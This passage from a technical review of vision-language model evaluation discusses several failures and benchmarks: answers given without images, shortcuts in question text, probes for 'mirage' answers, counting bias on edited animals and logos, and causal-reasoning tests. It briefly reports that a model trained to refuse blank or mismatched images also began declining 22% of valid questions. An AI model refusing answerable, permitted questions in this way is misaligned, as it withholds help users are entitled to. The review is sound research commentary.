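| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% | 22.1% |

The average mirage score in the table is 63%, or 47% after the correction for chance. The counts also conflict with the study's claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a different run.

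Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of them. On MedXpertQA-MM they were nearly tied before and after, with gaps of about 8 questions in 2,000 and 10 in 514. The change was larger on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points and ended up about a point behind.

B-Clean deletes many sound questions. Three models guessing independently would get at least one right answer on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones, so luck could account for much of the roughly 75% of questions that B-Clean deleted. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from pure guessing. GPT-5.5 lowered the count by returning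 an empty reply to 79% of all questions when given no image. Excluding yes/no questions, the rule flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, on which lucky guesses are rare.

The last column of the table also gives evidence of how the models use images. All three models had answered every remaining question wrongly without the image, so a model that repeated its text-only answers would score zero. On MMMU-Pro they scored between 67% and 73%, so the images were changing their answers. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is lower than guessing would give. It may have often repeated its text-only answers, or the remaining questions may have been hard, with plausible wrong options.

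### What a missing image can show

If a model can answer a question from the text alone, the question contains a shortcut, but the model may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5.1 got 48% of MMMU-Pro right without images, and on those questions the text and the image may both lead to the correct answer. Removing the image shows that the text was enough, but not which one the model uses when it has both. The same limit applies to driving models that plan well without camera input.

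Reactions to the study have often overlooked this distinction. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus took the study as support for the view that these models don't understand images, and concluded that jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques are developed. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) responds to similar claims on social media by arguing that the results are about the benchmarks and leave open how well the models see. I think the second reading is right for the accuracy results, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. But the Phantom-0 results do show a failure of the models, because describing an X-ray that isn't there is an error however good or bad the benchmarks are.

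How much the text gives away depends heavily on the questions. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images and their questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Six small open models answered 40 to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images and only 5 to 9% without them. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar contrast between subjects. Averaged over their five models, images raised accuracy from 12% to 89% on scanned documents, but only from 41% to 43% on MedXpertQA-MM. (A tight limit on the length of replies may have held down the last figure, since GPT-5.1 gained almost 22 points from the images in the Stanford study.)

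Agrawal and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that models rely on the question even when the image is present. They used a benchmark called VQA-CP, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The best model of the time lost 24 to 27 percentage points, according to *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed*.

Asadi and colleagues recommend removing each input in turn as a routine part of evaluation. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, does this with one control that removes the image and another that removes the question.

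### Newer models and wrong images

A model may also receive a blank image or somebody else's scan. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) paired questions from ten datasets with the right image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field or a black rectangle. The paper divides the number of mirages by all cases, including those with the right image, so its rate cannot exceed 75%. As a share of only the cases with a wrong or blank image, the rates were 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4.

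Those figures are probably too high. The judge checked only for uncertainty, so it counted an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues used a similar judge on ten open models and got rates of 70% to 98%. A second judge, which also received a caption of the image the model had been shown, gave rates of 45% to 88% for the same models. Even this judge flagged more mirages than human annotators did.

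Miah and colleagues then asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. The rate fell to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi-K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. So these models can usually detect that an image doesn't fit the question, but by default they answer anyway. Some weaker models improved much less, and Gemma3-4B still accepted about 81% of the wrong and blank images.

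Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to training. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best possible model overall, by exactly

$$L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When questions give away most of their answers, this difference is small, and training provides little pressure to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss rewards a model for declining.

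An experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, fits the second part of this explanation. Fine-tuning it on questions with their correct images raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%. When Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer, the rate fell to 6%, but the model also declined 22% of questions whose image was fine, up from 2%. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77%.

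### Looking for mirages when the image is there

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) ask whether the same behaviour occurs when the model does have the image. They can't tell from an answer alone, so they compare each answer with the one the model gives without the image. They label an answer "mirage-like" if the two answers are the same and use similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word-count vectors), and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, says that it can't answer or is unsure because the image is missing. They set aside cases where the model answers confidently both times but the answers or their wording differ.

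These labels are a behavioural proxy for whether the model used the image. A model that reads an X-ray correctly would still be labelled mirage-like if it finds what the text had already suggested. The other label is based only on the run without the image, so the model may still have ignored the image when it had one.

A probe could learn to predict the labels from the topic or style of the questions. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. When the five versions of a question produced both mirage-like and non-mirage-like answers, the team kept one of each as a contrastive pair. Both answers in a pair concern the same image and nearly the same question.

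They trained probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the residual stream, the running state that each layer of the language model reads and updates. Guessing would give 50%. The text classifier received only the words of the answers.

| Model and benchmark | Linear probe, image present | Text classifier | Probe on the difference between runs |
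|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis: VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis: MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis: MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen: VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen: MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen: MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The last column is the weakest evidence, though its results look impressive. Those probes use the model's internal state with the image minus its state without the image, and the run without the image also helps define the label. A probe that only detects whether the model refused in that run would score well without measuring how the model used the image when it had one.

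The linear probes avoid this problem. Their results suggest that a model's internal state when it is given an image contains some information about whether it would have given the same answer without one. The effect is modest. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probe barely beat the text classifier, and there were only 18 contrastive examples for training and validation.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that two mechanisms cause mirages. In text bias, the model answers from the question alone. In what they call spurious images, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't in the input and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the labels are easiest to predict on VQA-RAD, where the questions reveal little. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions behind mirage-like answers required the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

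They also measured how much the question text helps a model towards the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$ ("What is the answer?"):

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so if the logarithm is natural, the question typically made the correct answer about three times as probable. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the question typically made the correct answer less probable. If VQA-RAD questions don't point to the answer, text bias is a poor explanation for confident answers to them.

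This is suggestive, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways, including subject and question format. If a mixture of two mechanisms were making the labels hard to predict on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, separating questions that need the image from those that don't should have helped, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. The probes also detected no signal in the image encoder or the projector, so any false image would have to form inside the language model.

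Ben-Levi and colleagues call the split a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work. Such a test would change the internal state a probe has identified and check whether the answer also changes. Another approach is to edit the picture, which requires no access to the model's internals. If the edit makes the expected answer wrong, for example by giving an animal an extra leg, a model that answers from its prior will get the question wrong even though it was given the image.

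## Counting the legs of altered animals

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, asked models to count the legs of five-legged dogs and the stripes on four-striped Adidas shoes. The correct count is visible in such pictures, but it conflicts with what the model has learned to expect. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 464 pictures in seven domains, each at three sizes.

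o4-mini listed 100 well-known animal species, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the pictures by eye and kept one clear picture per species, which left 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. They used image generators for the logos too, and wrote code to draw the other five domains. The questions are neutral and don't name the subject ("How many legs does this animal have?").

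The test covered five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Before the test, all five correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures, which came from every domain except the grids. So the models could recognize the subjects and give their usual counts. This doesn't show that they can count, because recalling the usual number gives the same answer as counting when the picture is unaltered.

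| Domain | What the researchers altered | Accuracy | Answers matching the expected wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, circles or similar parts | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
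| Optical illusions | Sizes or angles, so that the famous answer is wrong | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

Average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted, usually the normal count. The illusions distort both averages, because their questions are yes/no and half of the pictures are unaltered originals. Without the illusions, accuracy is 11.4% and the share of predicted answers is 80.1%. The grids are also unusual, because they have no usual count to remember and the predicted answer comes from the neighbouring cells.

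The pictures are not hard for people. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers for between 0.2 and 2 seconds, and accuracy on the altered ones was 50% at the shortest time and 94% at the longest.

### Removing the background

Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds and asked the same counting questions. Average accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38.14%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

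A dog has the same number of legs in a meadow as on a blank page, so the background is not decision-relevant. If removing it changes a model's answer, that answer depended partly on something other than the legs. The figures allow a rough estimate of selectivity, the measure introduced with the wet-road example. The models gave the usual answer for every unaltered picture and for about 76% of altered ones, so altering the number of legs changed about 24% of answers. Removing the background changed at least 41%. Selectivity was therefore about −0.16 or lower, meaning the models responded more to the irrelevant edit than to the relevant one.

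The edit was not a clean one, however. In a related experiment, Vo and colleagues describe background removal for animals as cropping to the lower half of the picture, where the legs are. A crop like that also removes the head and most of the body, so the likely cause of the wrong answers is recognition of the animal and not the meadow behind it. Cropping could also simply make the legs easier to see. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested this second explanation by giving eight models crops and enlargements of the altered region. For counting questions, even the more helpful kind of view lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. (Their prompts reminded the models of the usual count, which makes the test harsher.)

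In VLMBias, almost half of the answers that moved away from the usual count moved to another wrong number. These other errors rose from about 7% to 27% of answers. So even without the cue that triggers the prior, a model often still can't count the legs.

### How a strong prior outweighs visible evidence

Suppose that a model has learned to expect four legs on a dog rather than five by 99 to 1. It then receives a picture of a five-legged dog, and what it extracts from the pixels favours five by 20 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

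$$\frac{P(4 \mid \text{image})}{P(5 \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(4)}{P(5)} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid 4)}{P(\text{image} \mid 5)} = \frac{99}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} \approx 5$$

Four is still about five times as likely as five, so a model that outputs the most probable answer will say "four" for every such picture, not just for five-sixths of them. This may be why accuracy on the animals is close to zero, and why o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the same answer about 93% of the time when Vo and colleagues repeated the test.

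Removing the background would weaken the prior. If the prior odds of four legs over five are 9 to 1 when only the legs are visible, the same evidence makes five about twice as likely as four. The human results also fit this explanation. A 0.2-second glance provides weak evidence, and people gave the usual count for 34% of the altered animals at that speed, compared with 5% at 2 seconds.

A clear photograph of five legs should be much stronger evidence than 20 to 1, so the example also assumes that the model extracts little from the picture. Vo and colleagues looked for where the evidence is lost in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a very small open model. A probe on its image encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, and a probe on the last layer of its language model did so with 89% accuracy. But the model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

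They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. This calls for caution, first because the five-legged pictures had been through an extra round of editing, so the probes may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs. Second, the model scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, although the probes were almost perfect on the same task. The model has no prior to overcome there, so it uses visual information badly even without a conflict.

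### Paired pictures with marked regions

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built a larger set of animals and objects to study where the bias arises. It has 554 pairs of pictures in 17 categories, from birds to currency symbols. For each pair, an image generator drew an ordinary picture and then a version with a different number of one part, such as a cat with three tails, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The researchers checked every pair by hand and had the generator redo those that failed. They also marked the altered parts with boxes and masks, so that an experimenter can change only those parts or only the rest of the picture.

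Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the animal's usual number of legs. Humans scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but the comparison somewhat favours them because each human answer is a majority vote of 25 people. These people also knew to expect unusual counts, since they had qualified on a trial in which six of ten pictures were altered.

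The models gave the usual count for roughly two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36% of those with parts added. In ordinary photographs, a leg that seems to be missing is often hidden behind another, so three visible legs would be weak evidence that an animal doesn't have four, while an extra leg has no such everyday explanation.

To find the trigger, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in each question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy hardly changed, so the models must have been identifying the subject from the picture. Vo and colleagues had found that naming the subject lowered accuracy by almost 5 points for two models, but the name made no difference for animals, and nearly all of the drop came from other domains, such as flags and chess pieces.

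Next, they blurred everything except the marked parts, which stayed sharp and the same size while the subject became harder to recognise. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. This is a cleaner intervention than removing the background, and it supports the same conclusion, but the effect is much smaller. A blurred parrot with sharp legs may still be recognisable as a bird, so the blurring probably removed only part of the trigger.

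### Attempts to weaken the prior

Telling a model to ignore what it knows has little effect. Instructing models to answer only from what is visible raised average accuracy on VLMBias by 1.9 points, and asking them to check again raised it by 2.7. In CounterCount, warning models that some pictures had been altered added 4.3 points.

Vo and colleagues also gave two models labeled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10% to 61%, but it may not have needed to count, because the five-legged example suggests the right answer for most of them. For o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy reached only 8%. Nearly four-fifths of its answers were other wrong numbers, which is hard to explain if the prior alone stopped it from counting.

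Longer reasoning gives mixed results. When Vo and colleagues grouped answers by the number of reasoning tokens, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while the share of answers giving the animal's usual number of legs kept falling. They call the decline in accuracy overthinking. But the length of reasoning was left to the models, and they may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, so the length may not have caused the decline. Alzahrani and colleagues tested the effect more directly by switching reasoning on and off in four open models. Turning it on raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

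Contrastive decoding tries to subtract the prior. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image $v$ and once with a distorted or blank one $v^*$, and the second set of scores serves as an estimate of what it would answer from its prior. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced the best-known version, to stop models from reporting objects that aren't in the picture. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) gives the formula as

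$$p(y \mid v, v^*, q) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid v, q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid v^*, q)\big]$$

where $y$ is a possible next token, $q$ the question and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction.

In the dog example, suppose that with the distorted image the model's odds are exactly its prior, 99 to 1 in favor of "four". With the real image, they are 99 to 20. The formula applies the prior once and the visual evidence $1+\alpha$ times, so the odds become 99 to $20^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, that is 99 to 400, and the model answers "five".

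This works only if the distorted image hides the legs but keeps the subject recognisable. A black rectangle hides the whole dog, so subtracting its scores removes the prior evoked by the question but leaves the prior evoked by recognising the dog, which matters most if CounterCount is right about the trigger.

*MAGIC* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly, with the same answer when it was given a black image. The standard version raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, from 6% to 17% on these questions. The paper's own method reached 29%. It applies the correction only when the model's top two answers are close, and then sometimes adds back visual evidence that the subtraction removed.

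These gains overstate the improvement because the test used only questions the model had got wrong, so changing an answer could not lower the score. On four-option questions, picking at random from the three other answers would score 33%. Across the full datasets, Qwen2-VL-7B went from 80.6% to 80.9% with the standard version and to 81.1% with the new one. On ViLP, a set of pictures designed to conflict with priors, the standard version gained 1.4 points and the new one did not improve the score. ViLP has few counting questions, so none of this is a direct test on altered animals.

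Alzahrani and colleagues tried to correct the errors by changing the models' attention. The models attended less to the marked parts when they answered wrongly, so the researchers added $\log \alpha$ to those parts' attention scores, which multiplies their attention weights by $\alpha$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If the legs had 10% of the attention, $\alpha = 2$ would give them about 18%. In some settings, the researchers also blocked attention to the rest of the image. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. This gain is an upper bound, because the method must be given the locations of the relevant parts and the figure uses the best of 12 settings for each model.

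Training has had larger effects. Moondream-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model trained to mark each object it counts with a point, got 74% on the VLMBias animals, where the five larger models averaged 2%. Molmo-72B scored 90% when it used pointing. These results resemble Haputhanthri and Campbell's finding that giving coordinates one object at a time eliminated binding errors. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn animals. Their accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but it improved much less on other subjects, so the models seem to have learned something about legs rather than a general habit of checking the picture.

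### Is it reasonable to rely on the prior?

Arguably, it is sensible for these models to answer with the usual number of legs. Five-legged dogs are extremely rare, and what looks like a fifth leg in a photograph is usually a tail or part of another dog. If 1 picture in 100 showed an abnormal number of legs, a model that always gave the usual number would be right 99% of the time. People make the same mistake when they only glance at a picture.

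The task is to count the legs in the picture, so if a dog has been edited to have five legs, the correct answer is five, whatever is true of real dogs. These facts about real animals explain why training would produce such a model, but they don't change the correct answer. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be taken as a question about the species. "Count the legs of this animal" is harder to read that way, and the five models did only about one point better on it. Even when instructed to count only what is visible, the CounterCount models got 54%.

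A prior is also least useful when someone most needs the model to examine the image, since people already know that dogs normally have four legs.

### Scores for newer models

The failure has shrunk somewhat, but models released in 2026 still have it. On VLMBias, GPT-5 scored 30.7% in 2025, up from 20.3% for the best of the original five models. Much of the gain came from chess pieces, where GPT-5 scored 85%, but it scored only 5% on the animals. Grok-4 scored 17.7% overall.

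CounterCount tested several 2026 models. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, with 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the altered ones. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. CounterCount's edits are often bolder than those in VLMBias (one giraffe has five heads), so its higher scores are not evidence of progress since 2025.

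These results are for models with reasoning switched off. Alzahrani and colleagues also tested four open models with reasoning on, which added only a few points. They did not do this for Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which might gain more.

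## Naming the evidence behind an answer

Some questions mention the part of the picture a model needs to examine, such as an animal's legs, but many don't. To answer "Have these people just married?", a model has to work out that the clothes and the cake are relevant and the chairs aren't. Pratama and colleagues built ViLCaR, a benchmark of about 12,500 questions, to test this step separately from the answer.

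Each question has a reference graph of the facts behind the correct answer. The graph contains objects, their attributes, the relations between them, and assumptions, which are background knowledge that the picture can't provide. For the wedding question, the objects include a cake and two people, one in a wedding dress and the other in a suit. One assumption is that a decorated cake strongly suggests a wedding. *CELLO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier generated 14,094 questions from graphs of which people and objects support or hold one another, but those graphs didn't include attributes or assumptions.

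A VLM drafts each ViLCaR graph, and object detectors and a CLIP-based score check that its elements are visible in the image. A language model without access to the image then removes each element it judges unnecessary to support the right answer. If the draft mentioned a chair, for example, the model would remove it because the answer "yes" follows without it. The aim is a minimal sufficient set, the smallest collection of facts from which the answer follows.

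Such a set can differ from the decision-relevant inputs. If the dress and the cake would each be enough to show that this is a wedding, neither is decision-relevant alone, like the two pedestrians in the road. The published graph keeps both, but pruning could have removed whichever it tried first, and a model that named the removed one would then lose credit. The language model might also guess the answer from the question, as models did in the mirage experiments, and then prune evidence needed for the answer.

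ViLCaR has three tasks. For causal attribution, the model must name the relevant attributes, such as the wedding dress. For causal inference, it must explain how those attributes lead to the answer. For example, people wear such clothes at weddings, so the couple has probably just married. For question answering, it only has to give the answer, "yes". Pratama and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

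| Task | No examples | Example questions and answers | Causal graphs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Causal inference | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.690 |
| Question answering | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.768 |

### Guidance or capacity

Pratama and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they lack structural guidance, and less because they can't reason. If so, guidance should help a lot, but adding graphs raised the attribution score by 0.030, about 6% of the distance to a perfect score. The test set has about 1,250 questions, so the rise in accuracy is about six more correct answers, which could easily be chance. These figures also come from the best of several ways of adding graphs.

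Pratama and colleagues don't state whether the guidance in the prompt was the graph for the question itself or graphs for other questions, though the label "few-shot" on one example suggests the latter. If the model had the question's own graph, it would only need to repeat it, so a score of 0.488 would point to a limit in the model or a fault in the scoring. If it had graphs for other questions, it could have raised its score just by imitating their style.

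Attribution scores depend on text similarity:

$$S = S_{\text{BERT}} \times S_{\text{W2V}} \times (1 + P_{\text{unigram}})$$

The first two terms estimate in different ways how close two expressions are in meaning, and the third adds a bonus for shared words. The reference facts are triplets such as "cake, typical, wedding", and the model gets credit if at least half of a triplet's elements have a close enough match. An answer that mentions a cake and a wedding could therefore pass without connecting them.

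For the inference score, another language model compares the explanation with the reference assumptions. In one example, the question was what would happen if one woman ordered something from another, and the reference answer was that she would get what she wanted. Without graphs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied that the image didn't provide enough information. This reply scored 0 on attribution but 0.64 on inference, close to the model's average of 0.652 for the whole test set. Since a refusal can score about as high as the average, the average is weak evidence of reasoning.

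With graphs in the prompt, the model identified a server and a customer and answered correctly. Pratama and colleagues attribute the original failure to poor selection of relevant facts rather than to perception. But the model described the customer as walking away from the counter in its first reply and towards the server in the later one, so it may have misperceived the scene.

The reference graphs are a further weakness. A VLM drafted them, and people checked only 30. The 15 annotators disagreed less than 15% of the time on each criterion, which is reassuring about those 30, but the rest could still contain errors. I don't think the results favour lack of guidance over lack of capacity as an explanation. A stronger test would give several models the correct graph for each question and score their answers against facts that people selected.

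### Which event caused which

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of matching free text. In *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and two sentences about the same events with cause and effect reversed. For example, one sentence says that rain caused a woman to hold an umbrella, and the other says that her holding the umbrella caused the rain. The sentences come from "why" questions in two older datasets and form two test sets, VQA-Causal with 1,947 cases and VCR-Causal with 3,511. Each case appears with 12 connecting phrases, such as "is caused by" and "results in".

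On VQA-Causal and VCR-Causal, guessing would give 50%, and people scored 98 to 99%. Nine models that score image-text matches, including CLIP, got between 48% and 54%. Among the generative models, LLaVA 1.6 did best, with 58% and 57% respectively, while Qwen3-VL-8B got 42% and 44%.

The models that score matches could usually recognise the events. In a control test, Weng and colleagues gave them four separate statements, two true ("it is raining") and two false ("it is sunny"). The models ranked both true statements above both false ones in 72 to 96% of cases, while random guessing would do so in 17%.

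The results for individual phrases show a more systematic pattern than guessing, even though the average is near 50%. Seven of the phrases put the effect first ("the umbrella is caused by the rain"), and five put the cause first. If a model ignores the connecting phrase and picks the sentence that starts with the umbrella 60% of the time, it will score 60% on the effect-first phrases and 40% on the cause-first ones, so the two scores will add up to 100%. The table gives averages calculated from the published VQA-Causal results.

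| Model | Effect first | Cause first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 58.1% | 42.5% | 101 |
| FLAVA | 40.9% | 59.2% | 100 |
| NegCLIP | 64.8% | 31.4% | 96 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 66.5% | 46.4% | 113 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 30.9% | 81 |
| CausalCLIP | 68.0% | 52.4% | 120 |

CLIP and FLAVA fit this pattern almost exactly. They prefer one order of events and show no sign of using the phrase that states which event caused the other. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be sensitive to word order, has an even stronger preference. LLaVA 1.6 makes some use of the phrase. Qwen3-VL-8B is harder to explain. Its sum is well below 100, which means it more often favours the reversed claim. This may be partly because Weng and colleagues scored each sentence separately, by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

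They trace the failure to training data. Only 0.08% of about 5.2 million captions from LAION-400M, a large collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contained a causal expression. In COCO, only 53 of 415,795 captions did. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned NegCLIP on 4,891 "why" questions turned into sentence pairs. The resulting model, CausalCLIP, scored 61% on VQA-Causal and 57% on VCR-Causal, which it had not trained on, up from 51% on both. Its sum of 120 shows that it had learned to use the connecting phrases to some extent.

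The lack of causal words in captions is a reasonable explanation for CLIP's results, since CLIP learned language from captions. It is a weaker explanation for the generative models, whose language models trained on ordinary text, where "because" is common.

The test is also weaker evidence about vision than it seems. Umbrellas don't cause rain, so a reader could choose the right sentence without seeing the image. To rule this out, Weng and colleagues included Vicuna 1.5, an older language model that received no images. It scored 51% on VQA-Causal and 56% on VCR-Causal, where its score was almost as high as LLaVA 1.6's. These low scores show that Vicuna couldn't do the task from text alone, but a stronger language model probably could.

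### Writing the cause as a chain

Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, ask models to write out causes and effects themselves. Their benchmark, CAGE, has 49,500 questions about 5,500 photographs, with the questions divided equally among Pearl's three levels. One question is what would happen to the umbrellas on a beach if a strong wind blew from the mountains. In one condition, the model only answers the question. In the other, it must first write a causal chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". The chain must have at least one arrow for intervention questions and at least two for counterfactual questions.

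GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers and chains from 0 to 10. If $T$ is a model's average score for plain answers and $C$ its average score for chains, the abstraction gap is

$$\text{AG} = \frac{T - C}{T}$$

A gap of 0 means the chains are as good as the answers, and a gap of 1 means the model produced no acceptable chains. Hoang and Hasan tested eight open models on 500 of the photographs and fine-tuned five of the models. The scores below are averages over intervention and counterfactual questions.

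| Model | Plain answers | Chains | Gap | Chains after fine-tuning | Replies in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 89.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.1 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 6.1 | – |
| InternVL2 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 0.57 | – | – |
| LLaVA-CoT | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 3.5 | – |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 10.9% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.8 | 1.1 | 0.84 | – | 9.0% |
| CogVLM2 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.88 | – | 1.6% |
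| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.7 | – |

Hoang and Hasan conclude that most of these models write fluent causal language without representing the causal structure. Size doesn't explain the differences, because the largest model, InternVL2 (76 billion parameters), still had a gap of 0.57.

The chains may test format as much as understanding, because a missing chain scores 0 whatever the reason. A model that understands the causes but ignores the instruction to draw arrows would have a gap close to 1. CogVLM2 answered 81% of the questions in plain text without a chain, and LLaVA-RLHF left 76% of its replies blank. Among the four models with published format figures, those that followed the format more often also had higher chain scores.

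Hoang and Hasan tested this objection on four models by asking for a list separated by commas instead of arrows. Qwen-VL-Chat's gap narrowed only from 0.50 to 0.40, and MiniGPT-4's widened from 0.70 to 0.99, so the arrow isn't the difficulty. But a comma-separated list is also an unusual format, and a model that fails to follow one instruction may fail to follow the other.

Having the models write the answer before the chain had a larger effect. Qwen-VL-Chat's gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14. MiniGPT-4's fell to 0.54 and mPLUG-Owl2's to 0.74. Qwen-VL-Chat could evidently produce the right chain for many of these questions. Hoang and Hasan attribute the improvement to the answer acting as a scaffold. That seems likely, but it also means a model can write a chain by rearranging its own text.

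The fine-tuning results are odd if the problem is a lack of causal understanding. Of the 45,000 training examples, 30,000 included a chain (association-level questions have none). Fine-tuning usually teaches a format easily, but MiniGPT-4's chain scores fell from 2.1 to 0.6. The scores were about as low when Hoang and Hasan left the chains out of the training data, so MiniGPT-4 apparently learned nothing from the chains, not even to write arrows. Hoang and Hasan suggest that fine-tuning can bring out an ability but can't create one. I suspect something also went wrong in training or prompting this model.

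LLaVA-RLHF had a gap of 0.84, while LLaVA-1.5, which shares its basic architecture, had a gap of only 0.05. Hoang and Hasan suggest that training on human feedback made LLaVA-RLHF less likely to produce structured output. If so, its larger gap reflects a change in how it writes and isn't evidence that it understands less.

Newer models do much better. Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, had none, scoring 8.5 for its chains and 8.6 for the text that followed them. The older models' weakness is therefore not a general limit of VLMs.

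### The same questions with four constraints

*CCRV-Bench*, from September 2026, tests stronger models. It has 800 questions about 100 photographs, in four groups: finding a cause, predicting an effect, diagnosing the cause of a visible state, and predicting the result of an intervention. Each question also appears in four constrained versions. For a photograph of a man catching a frisbee, the question is what he is doing that affects the frisbee.

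The symbol version labels the man and the frisbee "Node_D" and "Node_C", gives their positions, and does not allow their real names. The location version requires a point in the relevant part of the image as well as an explanation. Another version adds a false claim, that the man is ignoring the frisbee, for the model to check. The short version allows only four words and no punctuation ("man catches holds frisbee").

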